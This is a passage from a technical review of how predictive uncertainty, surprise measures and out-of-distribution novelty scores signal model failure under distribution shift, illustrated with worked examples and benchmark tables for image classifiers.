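# Predictive uncertainty, surprise and regime change: which signals warn that a model is failing

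## What uncertainty and surprise each measure

Many models in statistics and machine learning express their predictions as probabilities, such as a 70% chance of rain tomorrow. Two measures help people judge when to trust such a model. Predictive uncertainty measures how spread out the forecast is, and anyone with the model can compute it before the outcome is known. Surprise measures how poorly the model fits new data, such as an outcome it gave a low probability or an input unlike its training data.

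Uncertainty and surprise can diverge, especially when conditions change. A model fitted to old data can keep producing narrow forecasts after they stop being accurate, so its uncertainty stays low while its errors grow. A surprise signal might detect this mismatch, or it might only repeat in other units what the uncertainty had already shown. Telling these possibilities apart depends largely on definitions, because the literature uses both "uncertainty" and "surprise" for several different quantities.

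### Predictive uncertainty

The most useful definition starts from a decision. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, define uncertainty as the loss one should expect, going by the model's own probabilities, after taking the action those probabilities recommend. The choice of loss then fixes the measure. If the task is to name a single number and the penalty is squared error, the best action is the mean of the forecast and the expected loss is its variance. If the task is to state a whole distribution $p$ and the penalty for an outcome $y$ is $-\log p(y)$, the best action is to state the forecast as it stands, and the expected loss is the Shannon entropy:

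$$H = -\sum_y p(y)\log p(y).$$

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A forecast of 50% heads has an entropy of 0.693 nats, and a forecast that puts everything on one outcome has an entropy of zero. (For continuous outcomes an integral replaces the sum.)

In both cases the expectation is taken over the model's own forecast and uses no real outcomes, so a model can have very low entropy and be wrong every time. Bickford Smith and colleagues therefore stress that uncertainty differs from measured performance, and they hold that trusting a model requires some check against the world outside it.

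Researchers commonly split predictive uncertainty in two. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the data, epistemic uncertainty from ignorance about which model is right. The survey *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) illustrates them with a weather forecaster, who may be quite sure that the chance of rain is 50%, or may put it at 20% on so little data that the 20% is itself doubtful. When the parameters $\theta$ of a model are uncertain, the usual formula for an input $x$ is

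$$\underbrace{H(Y\mid x)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H(Y\mid x,\theta)\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I(Y;\theta\mid x)}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

The aleatoric term is the average entropy of the forecasts from individual parameter settings. The epistemic term is a mutual information, which *Variance-Gated Ensembles* (2026) describes as how much the predictions would change if one knew which parameters were correct. Suppose two networks each give a picture a 50% chance of showing a cat. Their average forecast has an entropy of 0.693 nats, all of it aleatoric. If one network instead gives 99% and the other 1%, the average is still 50% and the total entropy still 0.693 nats, but each network's forecast has an entropy of 0.056 nats, so the remaining 0.637 nats are epistemic.

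Three estimates of uncertainty are common. The one that needs the least computation uses a single classifier, whose last step (the softmax) turns raw scores into probabilities, and takes either the entropy of those probabilities or the largest one. Dropout sampling runs the same network many times on the same input, switching off a different random set of its units each time, and measures how much the answers vary. An ensemble consists of several networks trained from different random starting weights. Dropout sampling and ensembles allow total uncertainty to be split into its components, while softmax entropy gives only the total. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) compared all three methods on images, text and advertising data. It used ensembles of ten networks and found that five already gave most of the benefit.

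The split can be unreliable. Bickford Smith and colleagues show that, on small datasets, the epistemic term can be a poor estimate of how much uncertainty more data would remove. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) cites work by Tomov and colleagues in which existing estimators fall to near-random performance once the data contain appreciable noise. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives a counterexample to the idea that epistemic uncertainty is whatever uncertainty more data would remove. All the training inputs are at $x=0$, where the labels are coin flips. At $x=1$ the label equals a hidden bit. More examples at $x=0$ reveal nothing about that bit, but a single example at $x=1$ reveals it completely.

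Young also proves that ensemble disagreement can miss this ignorance. In one training regime, the networks converge on the same answer, so their disagreement falls to zero while the true epistemic uncertainty stays the same. In another, where the networks fit their training data exactly, the disagreement is noise left over from their random starting weights. Agreement within an ensemble is therefore weak evidence that the model is handling familiar inputs, and a surprise signal might detect unfamiliar inputs that the ensemble misses.

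### Outcome surprise and excess surprise

Neuroscientists have studied surprise for longer than engineers have and have defined it in more ways. *A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner, 2022) lists 18 definitions. Some measure the mismatch between a prediction and an observation, some the probability that the environment has changed, and some how much the observation changes the observer's beliefs. A further group corrects for the observer's confidence. In *Balancing New Against Old Information* (2016), the same improbable event is more surprising to an observer with firm beliefs about the world than to one who has hardly formed any.

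The version that matters most for forecasting is Shannon surprise, or surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what then happened:

$$S = -\log p(y).$$

An outcome with probability 0.5 has a surprise of 0.69 nats, and one with probability 0.01 has a surprise of 4.6 nats. This outcome surprise can be computed only once the outcome is known. It equals the log loss of the forecast, and *Anomaly detection using surprisals* (2026) notes that the surprisals of a dataset under a parametric model sum to the negative log-likelihood.

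Raw surprise can be high even when nothing unexpected has happened. *Mutual Information Surprise* (2025) gives the example of a dartboard on which every landing point is equally improbable, so each throw scores as highly surprising, though nobody watching would be surprised. One remedy, residual information surprise, subtracts the smallest surprise that any outcome could have produced. Another subtracts the forecast's entropy, which gives the excess surprise $S-H$. Both are zero for the dartboard. Residual surprise is never negative, so it averages above zero even for a perfect forecast, unless the forecast is flat, while excess surprise averages zero for any perfect forecast. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) use a scaled form of excess surprise, $(S-H)/H$, for language models in *From Simulation to Enaction*, because when a model samples a word from its own forecast, the word's expected surprise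 equals the forecast's entropy.

The same reasoning covers any forecast that is right. If outcomes really do come from $p$, the average of $-\log p(y)$ is $-\sum_y p(y)\log p(y)$, which is $H$ by definition, and the average of $S-H$ is zero. If they come from some other distribution $q$, the average surprise becomes $-\sum_y q(y)\log p(y)$, and this splits into a mismatch and a noise term. Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, set out the general form of that split, of which log loss is one case. Subtracting the forecast's entropy gives

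$$\mathbb{E}_q[S-H(p)] = \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) + \big[H(q)-H(p)\big].$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$ is zero when forecast and truth agree and positive otherwise. The bracket is positive when the world is noisier than the forecast implies and negative when it is quieter. The two can cancel, so an incorrect forecast can have an average excess surprise of zero, just as a correct one does. Computing the divergence alone would require knowing $q$. Alamri and colleagues likewise call the mismatch term in their own decomposition an oracle quantity, because the model alone does not determine it.

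### A worked example

Let the forecast be a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, written $N(0,1)$. Then

$$S = \tfrac12\log(2\pi)+\tfrac{y^2}{2},\qquad H=\tfrac12\log(2\pi e)=1.419,\qquad S-H=\frac{y^2-1}{2}.$$

An outcome of 0 has an excess surprise of −0.5 nats, an outcome of 1 has none, and an outcome of 3 has 4 nats. Now suppose the true distribution changes while the forecast stays the same.

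| True distribution (mean, variance) | Forecast entropy | Mismatch, KL | Change in noise, H(q) − H(p) | Mean excess surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N(0, 1) | 1.419 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| N(2, 1) | 1.419 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| N(0, 0.25) | 1.419 | 0.318 | −0.693 | −0.375 |
| N(0.6, 0.64) | 1.419 | 0.223 | −0.223 | 0 |

The entropy column is constant because the forecast never changes, so entropy misses the shift in the mean to 2, which excess surprise detects at once. When the variance drops to 0.25, the forecast is far too wide and the average excess surprise falls below zero. A monitor that raises an alarm only for high surprise would miss this. That is acceptable if the concern is the size of the errors, but less so for someone who pays for safety margins twice as wide as they need to be.

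In the last row, the mean has moved and the variance has shrunk by just enough to leave the average surprise unchanged. The change does show up in a much simpler statistic, the running average of the raw errors, which drifts to 0.6 and has a standard error of only 0.08 after a hundred observations. Whether the model has failed depends on the measure. Its mean squared error is still 1, but a forecaster who noticed the change could now reduce it to 0.64.

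Single observations are even harder to interpret. An outcome at least 3 standard deviations from the mean occurs about once in 370 draws even when the forecast is correct, so a 4-nat spike in surprise may reflect a new regime or just chance. Bayesian change-point methods address this by comparing how probable the observation would be if a change had occurred with how probable it would be if none had.

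### Surprise before the outcome

Outcome surprise is available only after the outcome occurs, so it can warn only about later predictions, and only to the extent that whatever went wrong persists. The delay is a day for a daily demand forecast and a year for a hospital model that predicts one-year survival.

Input surprise measures how unlike the training inputs a new input is, so it can be computed before the outcome is known. One can estimate it from a probability density over inputs, a learned novelty score, or a distance. A popular choice for image classifiers is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far the network's internal features for a new image lie from the typical features of the nearest known class, allowing for how much the features usually vary in each direction. A loss predictor, by contrast, is a second model that learns to predict the first model's loss on each input.

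Input surprise and predictive uncertainty measure different things, and Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, criticise the field for often confusing them. A cat-or-dog classifier may be unsure about a blurred photograph of a cat even though such photographs are common in its training data, and it may confidently label a photograph of an aeroplane "dog". They also criticise measures of input surprise that rely on features from the same classifier. They took a network trained only on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, and used the Mahalanobis distance to pick out pictures of dogs. This did barely better than chance, because the network's training had not required any feature that separates dogs from cats. A density model of the inputs does not necessarily solve this problem, since generative models sometimes assign higher likelihood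 to unfamiliar images than to familiar ones.

### Shift and failure

A distribution shift is any difference between the data used to build a model and the data it now receives. In a covariate shift, the inputs change but their relation to the outcome stays the same. For example, an image classifier trained on photographs may now receive cartoons, but a cartoon cat is still a cat. In concept drift, the relation itself changes, so the same patient record now corresponds to a different risk. Li and colleagues add semantic shift, in which new classes appear that the model has no label for. A regime change, which can take any of these forms, is a lasting change in the process that generates the data, as opposed to a single odd observation.

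Predictive uncertainty and input surprise depend only on the input and the fixed model, so neither can detect concept drift when the mix of inputs stays the same and only the outcomes change. Both signals keep the same distribution, however bad the predictions become. Detecting the change requires outcomes or a substitute for them. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) therefore bases its test for concept drift on inputs and labels together, and suggests using rules of thumb or auxiliary models to supply substitute labels where real ones are missing. *WATCH* (2025), a monitoring method, runs a main detector alongside one that uses only inputs to find the cause of a decline. If both raise an alarm, the diagnosis is an extreme covariate shift; if only the main one does, the relation between input and outcome must have changed.

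Many shifts in the data do no harm, as when a hospital admits more patients of a kind that its model already handles well. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) counts a shift as harmful only when the model's average loss rises too far above its normal level. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, make the same distinction for models that predict from tables of data. Their monitor briefly retrains the last part of the model to contradict its own predictions on a new batch while staying correct on a set of known examples. These two aims conflict when the new batch is familiar, but hardly at all when it has shifted badly. The paper reports that the resulting signal tracks how much harm a shift does rather than how large it is, and that it raises fewer false alarms on harmless shifts than methods that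 compare input distributions.

Failure without a shift is even more common. A classifier that is right 90% of the time in testing will be wrong on one input in ten in use, even if nothing has changed. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, the task of deciding whether an input comes from a distribution other than the training one, is not designed to find those errors. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) cites several studies in which methods tuned for OOD detection do less well at detecting failures. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) observes that researchers mostly evaluate the two tasks separately, though a system in use faces both at once.

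Shift also undermines calibration, the main reason for trusting uncertainty. A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities agree with observed frequencies, so that events to which it gives 80% happen about 80% of the time. The usual summary, expected calibration error, sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins. A forecaster who always states the long-run average is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell one case from another. Ovadia and colleagues tested calibration under shift by distorting test images in 16 ways at five strengths. Temperature scaling, which corrects a network's confidence using held-out data, worked well on undistorted images but progressively worse as the distortion grew. Ensembles degraded less. In an earlier experiment with networks for handwritten digits, most methods gave confident, low-entropy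 predictions on images from an unrelated set.

### The test for added information

None of this shows yet that surprise is useful. Let $F$ stand for failure, $U$ for the predictive uncertainty and $S$ now for a surprise signal of either kind. The signal carries incremental information if

$$I(F;S\mid U)=H(F\mid U)-H(F\mid U,S)>0,$$

which means that among predictions of equal uncertainty, the surprise still helps to separate those that fail from those that do not. To check this, one fits two predictors of failure, one from $U$ and another from $U$ and $S$, and compares them on data that neither fit has used. If log loss scores the comparison and both fits are good, the average improvement estimates $I(F;S\mid U)$. The fresh data are essential, since an extra variable will nearly always improve the fit on the data that set its coefficients.

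Most studies instead report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen failure above a randomly chosen success, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. In out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, the AUROC is calculated for foreign inputs against familiar ones, so it is easy to mistake success at one task for success at the other. Even an AUROC for failure does not answer the question if it is calculated for the surprise signal alone.

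Suppose a model makes 1,000 predictions. Half have high uncertainty and fail 40% of the time, and the other half have low uncertainty and fail 5% of the time. One surprise score is a noisy copy of the uncertainty that matches it for a random 90% of predictions. Its AUROC is 0.70, but it adds no information beyond the uncertainty, because it is unrelated to failure among equally uncertain predictions. A second score flags only low-uncertainty predictions, 20 of the 25 that fail and 25 of the 475 that succeed. Its AUROC is 0.53, which most readers of a results table would overlook. But 44% of the 45 predictions it flags fail, compared with about 1% of the other low-uncertainty predictions. It adds 0.041 nats of information about failure per prediction to the 0.097 that the uncertainty provides alone.

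A test of whether outcome surprise signals failure succeeds by definition if failure means a high log loss on the same prediction, because the surprise and the log loss are the same number. The test is informative only if it uses surprise at earlier outcomes to anticipate failures in later predictions, or if failure means something else, such as a robot dropping an object.

What any one study can establish therefore depends on the answers to four questions.

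1. When is the signal available? A score that arrives before the outcome can stop an action. One that arrives afterwards can at best prompt somebody to retrain or withdraw the model.
2. Which uncertainty baseline did the researchers compare it with? A gain over the softmax probability of a single network may vanish against an ensemble, and a comparison with no baseline says nothing about $I(F;S\mid U)$.
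3. What counted as failure? Wrong labels, rising average loss and foreign inputs are different targets, and a signal can be good at one and useless for the others.
4. How much did the signal add once the uncertainty was already in use, on data that played no part in fitting either?

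## Image classifiers: confidence against novelty scores

Image classifiers are a convenient first case because researchers can blur a test image, or replace it with an image of something the model was not trained on, and know exactly what changed. The classifier's confidence (its largest softmax probability) and a novelty score (a measure of how surprising the input is) can both be computed before anyone knows the correct label, so people could use either to withhold a prediction or refer it to a person. The main question is whether the novelty score detects mistakes that confidence misses.

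### Confidence as the shift grows

Ovadia and colleagues ran what they believed was the first rigorous large-scale comparison of uncertainty methods under shift. They tested softmax confidence, temperature scaling, dropout sampling, ensembles and variational inference, which learns a range of plausible values for each weight. They also tested variants that need less computation because they treat only the last layer this way. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes, such as frogs and lorries) and on ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes), then tested them on increasingly distorted images. They also gave the CIFAR-10 networks photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset, which fit none of the ten classes.

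A blurred frog is still a frog, so accuracy remains measurable on the distorted images. So does the Brier score, the squared distance between the forecast and what turned out to be true:

$$\text{Brier}=\sum_k \big(p_k-\mathbb{1}[y=k]\big)^2.$$

The Brier score is 0 for a forecast that is certain and right, 2 for one that is certain and wrong, and 0.9 for one that spreads its probability evenly over ten classes. The results below are for CIFAR-10, over all 80 distorted versions of the test set. A quarter of the versions gave a result at least as bad as the upper quartile.

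| Method | Brier, median | Brier, upper quartile | Calibration error, median | Calibration error, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.425 | 0.747 | 0.127 | 0.288 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.392 | 0.670 | 0.049 | 0.180 |
| Dropout sampling | 0.349 | 0.633 | 0.034 | 0.174 |
| Ensemble | 0.299 | 0.572 | 0.037 | 0.110 |

At the upper quartile, the single network's Brier score is a little below the 0.9 it would get by giving every class the same probability, and its confidence differs from its accuracy by 29 percentage points. The ensemble does much better. Size alone does not explain this, since a single network with twice as many filters (the pattern detectors in each layer) was no better at medium or high shift.

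The ranking was less stable on other data. On handwritten digits, variational inference had the lowest accuracy when the images were clean but the best Brier scores when they were heavily rotated or shifted. It was hard to get working on ImageNet. On advertising data, temperature scaling gave slightly worse Brier scores than no correction.

Foreign inputs have no correct label, so we can examine only confidence and entropy. Temperature scaling gave the highest entropy on the house numbers, but a method that flattens every forecast will also raise the entropy on familiar images. In a supplementary experiment, the team trained classifiers on DNA from ten classes of bacteria and tested them on a mixture that included 60 unknown classes. Even with the best method, predictions made with at least 90% confidence were right less than 65% of the time.

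Later work has mostly confirmed these more pessimistic findings. Li and colleagues tested 14 image networks, some much more recent, using confidence and related scores. When they set each threshold to accept 95% of familiar images, it also accepted, on average, more than 60% of unfamiliar ones.

The good results for ensembles need further qualification, because epistemic uncertainty shrinks as a model trains on more familiar data, even though unfamiliar inputs remain just as unfamiliar. Li and colleagues showed this in a classifier for aeroplanes, dogs and trucks whose last layer had a probability distribution over its weights. More training data narrowed the distribution and made the classifier worse at detecting unfamiliar images, approaching the performance of an ordinary network.

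### How novelty scores work

A classifier first turns an image into a long list of numbers called features. The last layer combines these into one number per class, called a logit, and softmax converts the logits into probabilities. Novelty scores differ mainly in which of these stages they use.

The Mahalanobis distance uses the features. One runs the training images through the network, computes the average features $\mu_c$ of each class $c$, and estimates a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much the features vary around those averages and how they vary together. A new image with features $e(x)$ then gets the score

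$$d(x)=\min_c\,(e(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(e(x)-\mu_c).$$

The inverse matrix scales deviations in each direction relative to the usual spread in that direction. Suppose two features are uncorrelated, one with a standard deviation of 1 and the other of 0.1. A deviation of 1 then adds 1 to the score in the first feature and 100 in the second. Nearest-neighbour scores measure the distance to the closest few training images, so they don't assume that each class forms a single cloud. *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (Liang, Peng and Sun, 2024) found that such a score depends heavily on the number of neighbours, the task and the classifier.

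Other scores use the logits $z_k$ before softmax. One takes the largest logit. Another, the energy score, is a smooth version of it:

$$E(x)=\log\sum_k e^{z_k}.$$

With this sign, a low energy score suggests novelty. Suppose one image has logits of 10, 5 and 0, and another has 5, 0 and −5. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so it gives both images a confidence of 99.3%. Their energy scores are about 10 and 5, because the energy score also reflects how strongly the network responded overall. But it rises when one class's logit increases relative to the others, so it mixes novelty with ordinary confidence. Virtual-logit matching (ViM) combines the logits with a measure of how far an image's features depart from the directions in which training features mostly vary. A network can also learn a novelty score directly, as in random network distillation, which matters more in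 robotics.

### The likelihood of a generative model

Every score based on a classifier is limited by what that classifier has failed to learn. A generative model, which learns to produce images like those in its training set, seems to avoid this problem. Many such models can compute the probability density $p(x)$ of an image $x$, and the image's input surprise is then $-\log p(x)$.

*Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick et al., 2018) undermined the idea that generative models give lower likelihoods to unfamiliar images. Models trained on CIFAR-10 gave higher likelihoods to images of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 photographs, so the house numbers scored as less surprising.

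One explanation is that few samples may fall where the density is highest. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. Suppose each number in familiar images is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and that in foreign images the variance is only 0.25. Under a perfect model of the familiar images, the foreign ones are less surprising by 1,152 nats on average. They lie near the centre, where the density is highest but familiar images almost never fall. Images of house numbers similarly vary less than CIFAR-10 photographs. This suggests flagging images whose surprise is unusually low as well as unusually high, an approach based on what statisticians call typicality. Li and colleagues object that different notions of typicality can give very different results, and that the choice among them can be arbitrary.

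In *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) argue that estimation error in the models is a more plausible explanation for the failures. A collection of frog and lorry images contains practically no close-ups of house numbers, so a correct model should assign such close-ups almost zero density. They show that even a very small estimation error can ruin detection. They also prove that, without some assumption about which out-of-distribution inputs matter, no method can guarantee better results than guessing.

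The two explanations have different implications for better models. If Zhang and colleagues are right, a sufficiently accurate model would solve the problem, but the evidence so far is discouraging. Li and colleagues trained generative models of different sizes on photographs of celebrities, and the models with better likelihoods were not consistently better at detecting CIFAR-10 images. They also took the Mahalanobis score, which amounts to a simple density model of the features, and gradually replaced its covariance matrix with the identity matrix, which ignores how the features vary. This improved the detection of unfamiliar data even though it worsened the fit to familiar data. A better likelihood is therefore a poor guide to better detection, although these results don't refute Zhang and colleagues, since all existing models have small errors.

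Le Lan and Dinh (2020) raise a more basic difficulty in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*. A density depends on the way one describes the data. If a reversible function turns $x$ into $u$, then

$$p_U(u)=p_X(x)\left|\frac{dx}{du}\right|.$$

The likelihood of an image depends on how its file represents brightness and colour, and the data don't determine which representation is right for measuring novelty. The same problem arises with a standard normal variable. If each value is replaced by its percentile, 0 becomes 0.5 and 4 becomes 0.99997. No information is lost, because the conversion can be reversed. But percentiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so every value now has the same density, and by this measure an observation four standard deviations out is no more surprising than one at the mean.

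It would help to score each input by the ratio of its density among foreign data to its density among familiar data. Changing how inputs are described multiplies both densities by the same factor, which cancels in the ratio. However, the foreign density is rarely known. Li and colleagues give an example with familiar data from $N(0,1)$ and foreign data from $N(2,1)$. Scoring by the exact familiar density gives an AUROC of 0.855. A model whose mean is far below zero fits the familiar data very poorly, but the surprise it assigns rises steadily with $x$, and its AUROC is 0.921. The same model would do worse than chance if the foreign data were centred on −2.

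### Finding mistakes instead of foreign images

In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) tested how well both confidence and novelty scores detect when a classifier's label is wrong, because detecting foreign images is not the same as detecting mistakes.

Their measure was the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), which is the average error rate among the remaining predictions as the least confident are discarded one at a time, starting with the full set. Lower is better. With four predictions, one of them wrong, the AURC is 0.06 if the wrong one has the lowest confidence and 0.52 if it has the highest. Unlike the AUROC for failures, the AURC also rewards a method for making fewer mistakes.

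The choice of metric can change which method scores better. ConfidNet is an add-on network that estimates the probability the classifier gave to the true class. On CIFAR-10 and the 100-class CIFAR-100, it ranked the classifier's errors better than dropout sampling did. But dropout also made the classifier more accurate, and it had the better AURC, with 67.0 against ConfidNet's 72.7 on CIFAR-100 (both multiplied by 1,000; lower is better).

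The benchmark covered six datasets, including tissue slides and wildlife photographs, and two types of classifier, a convolutional network and a newer design, the vision transformer. The test images included ordinary ones, distorted ones, unseen varieties of known classes, and entirely new classes. Some new classes were similar to the known ones, and others were very different, such as house numbers for a classifier of animals and vehicles. In the tests with new classes, Jaeger and colleagues left out the classifier's mistakes on familiar images so that the results would show how well each score rejected images of new classes.

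Softmax confidence, from a single run or averaged over dropout samples, was best or close to best on everything except new classes. The comparison with Mahalanobis distance on the vision transformer shows this pattern (AURC multiplied by 1,000).

| Test images | Softmax confidence | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ordinary | 14.2 | 21.4 |
| CIFAR-100, distorted | 69.0 | 83.4 |
| CIFAR-100, unseen varieties of known classes | 70.0 | 158 |
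| CIFAR-100 with CIFAR-10 as foreign | 238 | 219 |
| CIFAR-100 with TinyImageNet as foreign | 255 | 222 |
| CIFAR-100 with house numbers as foreign | 456 | 470 |
| Wildlife photographs with unseen classes | 267 | 360 |

In relative terms, the novelty score does worst on unseen varieties, such as an unfamiliar breed of a familiar animal. The classifier often labels these images correctly, but filtering by novelty score discards those correct answers because the images are novel, while filtering by confidence doesn't reject an image just for being unusual.

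The Mahalanobis distance does not always perform best, even on new classes. Its largest gain in the table is on TinyImageNet, but that result may overstate its advantage. TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet, on which the transformer was pretrained, so the transformer's features were already suited to images that count as new in the test.

Jaeger and colleagues also found that many comparisons put softmax confidence at an unfair disadvantage. Computers usually store softmax probabilities with 32 bits, and a very confident classifier produces many that round to exactly 1, which erases the differences between them. For the transformer on CIFAR-10, the AUROC for detecting errors was 0.859 with 32 bits and 0.949 with 64. Some methods reported to outperform softmax confidence may therefore have done so only because of rounding.

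Dropout sampling, which earlier results supported, generally helped the convolutional network, but with the transformer it worsened the AURC on shifted tissue slides from 62.5 to 304. The benchmark did not include ensembles, which did best in the comparison by Ovadia and colleagues, so the baseline that outperformed the novelty scores was probably not the strongest available.

Results on video are similar. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* compared scores on four datasets of human action clips. Softmax confidence was clearly better at finding errors than the energy score and the largest logit on three of the datasets, but all three scores performed almost equally on the fourth, EPIC-Kitchens.

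### Are novelty scores answering the wrong question?

Most of these scores were designed to detect images from a different distribution, so their weaker results at detecting failures might be excusable. Li and colleagues argue that scores taken from a classifier are also unsuited to their original purpose. Feature-based scores measure whether an image produces unusual features, and confidence measures whether the classifier is unsure which familiar label to choose. Neither shows whether the image came from a different distribution.

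Li and colleagues illustrate feature-based failure with the network trained without dogs, whose Mahalanobis distances barely picked out dogs (AUROC 0.537). Its features for dogs overlap almost entirely with its features for cats. To check whether larger models have the same problem, they trained a linear classifier on features from both familiar and foreign images. A real detector never gets labelled examples of the foreign images it will meet, but even with this advantage the classifier could not separate the two groups completely. On a set of foreign images chosen to resemble ImageNet, its error stayed above 5% even with features from a very large model pretrained on internet-scale data. They call this error irreducible, which is a little strong, since a non-linear classifier might have done better.

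Much of the remaining error came from features irrelevant to the comparison. Restricting the Mahalanobis distance to the most useful directions raised its AUROC by more than ten percentage points on average. But the best directions for one foreign dataset made detection worse on others, so nobody could have chosen them in advance.

Classifiers trained on ImageNet have the same distribution of uncertainty on pictures of striped textures as on familiar photographs, and every logit-based score did about as well as chance at telling the two apart. Uncertainty can also be high on familiar photographs that show several objects, because more than one label would be correct. Scores based on uncertainty separate these photographs from unfamiliar images with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

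This second mistake matters less when the goal is to catch errors. A classifier that gives two labels similar probabilities is more likely to pick the wrong one, wherever the image came from. Confidence is therefore fairly well suited to finding mistakes on familiar classes, though not to finding foreign images.

Two obvious fixes have serious drawbacks. The first, outlier exposure, trains the classifier to be unsure about a collection of foreign pictures. It improved detection on most of the benchmarks Li and colleagues tried, but lowered accuracy on shifted versions of familiar classes by more than 10%. The second adds a "foreign" class. Li and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of foreign objects. It rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but did badly at rejecting hamsters and mice, which are closer to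 porcupines.

The best reason to be less pessimistic is theoretical. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) proves that detection can be impossible to learn even when familiar and foreign inputs never coincide, but that it becomes learnable if a gap of known minimum size separates them. A detector can then accept any input within that distance of a training example and reject the rest. This rule never accepts a foreign input, and with enough examples it accepts nearly all familiar ones. It is very close to a nearest-neighbour score, which suggests that such scores work in practice because real data often have gaps.

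The result conflicts less with the argument of Li and colleagues than it first appears to. Distance can detect foreign images only when the network's features separate them from familiar ones. Training a network to tell familiar classes apart does not ensure this separation, and the network may, for example, give dogs the same features as cats.

Some apparent failures also come from faulty tests. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) reports that a widely used benchmark included a class from the training data in its foreign set. Correcting this raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911. The paper presents this finding as complementary to Li and colleagues' argument, since correcting a benchmark does not give the network features it never learned.

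### Combining the two

Combining confidence and novelty scores could still help if they fail on different images. Li and colleagues tested this by putting the Mahalanobis distance and softmax confidence on a common scale and adding them. The sum detected foreign textures better than either score alone for some models. It had no clear advantage on two other foreign datasets, one of which consisted of photographs of plants and animals. ViM was no more consistent than the sum.

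Those tests examined how well scores detect foreign images, whereas Liang and colleagues examined errors, using an ImageNet classifier with 88.8% accuracy. One of their scores, SIRC, combines softmax confidence with a novelty score. It largely follows confidence when an image looks ordinary and gives a lower score when the image looks novel. They also proposed a simple alternative, the logit margin, which is the gap between the two largest logits and uses no separate novelty score. Multiplying all the logits by a constant changes how softmax ranks images but not how the margin ranks them. The table gives the AURC, the average error rate among accepted predictions, as a percentage.

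| Score | Familiar images | Familiar and foreign | Familiar, distorted and foreign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 3.38 | 12.6 | 6.56 |
| SIRC (confidence and novelty) | 3.36 | 13.7 | 6.52 |
| Nearest neighbours | 4.58 | 10.8 | 7.16 |
| ViM | 8.31 | 13.4 | 10.7 |
| Energy | 6.90 | 18.1 | 11.8 |
| Logit margin | 2.39 | 11.7 | 5.43 |

On familiar images, adding novelty to confidence improved the result by 0.02 percentage points, while replacing softmax with the margin improved it by 1 point. For errors on familiar classes, a better measure of confidence helped far more than a measure of novelty. The video study is consistent with this. Its combined model is less confident than the image-only or motion-only part more often on misclassified clips than on correctly classified ones. The study uses this pattern to improve the model's training, and the final score is still the largest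 softmax probability.

Novelty scores help when images come from foreign classes. Every prediction on such an image is wrong, so detecting the image also detects the error. The nearest-neighbour score reduced the AURC from 12.6 with softmax to 10.8, but half of that gain disappears if the baseline is the margin instead. The score also had an advantage because Liang and colleagues used the number of neighbours that worked best in their experiments. SIRC, which combines confidence with novelty, did worse than confidence alone, so a combined score can lose the benefit of its novelty component.

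The difference between softmax and the margin is even larger when users accept only the safest predictions. When the thresholds keep at most a tenth of the familiar and foreign images, the average error rate is 13.1% with softmax, 1.2% with nearest neighbours and 1.0% with the margin. Researchers who compared only softmax with nearest neighbours would have attributed the large improvement to novelty, although a better confidence score can match it.

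None of these experiments directly measures how much information one score adds to the other. Combining two scores by a fixed rule, such as adding them, can fail even when both contain useful information, because the rule may weight them wrongly. Fitting the weights to data would avoid this, but it requires examples of foreign images, and weights that suit one kind of foreign image may not suit another.

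The value of a novelty score also depends on how often foreign images appear. Nearest neighbours beat both softmax and the margin on a mixture that was about 26% foreign images. The last column of the table adds 19 distorted copies of each of the 50,000 familiar images, which reduces the foreign share to less than 2%, and nearest neighbours did worse than both on that mixture. A hospital whose scanner occasionally produces a blurred image of a known condition would do better to improve its confidence score. Researchers whose wildlife camera regularly photographs species missing from the classifier's list have more reason to try a novelty score. They should test it on some of those species first, because the Mahalanobis distance did worse than plain confidence on wildlife photographs with unseen classes.

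## Predicting a model's loss better than the model does

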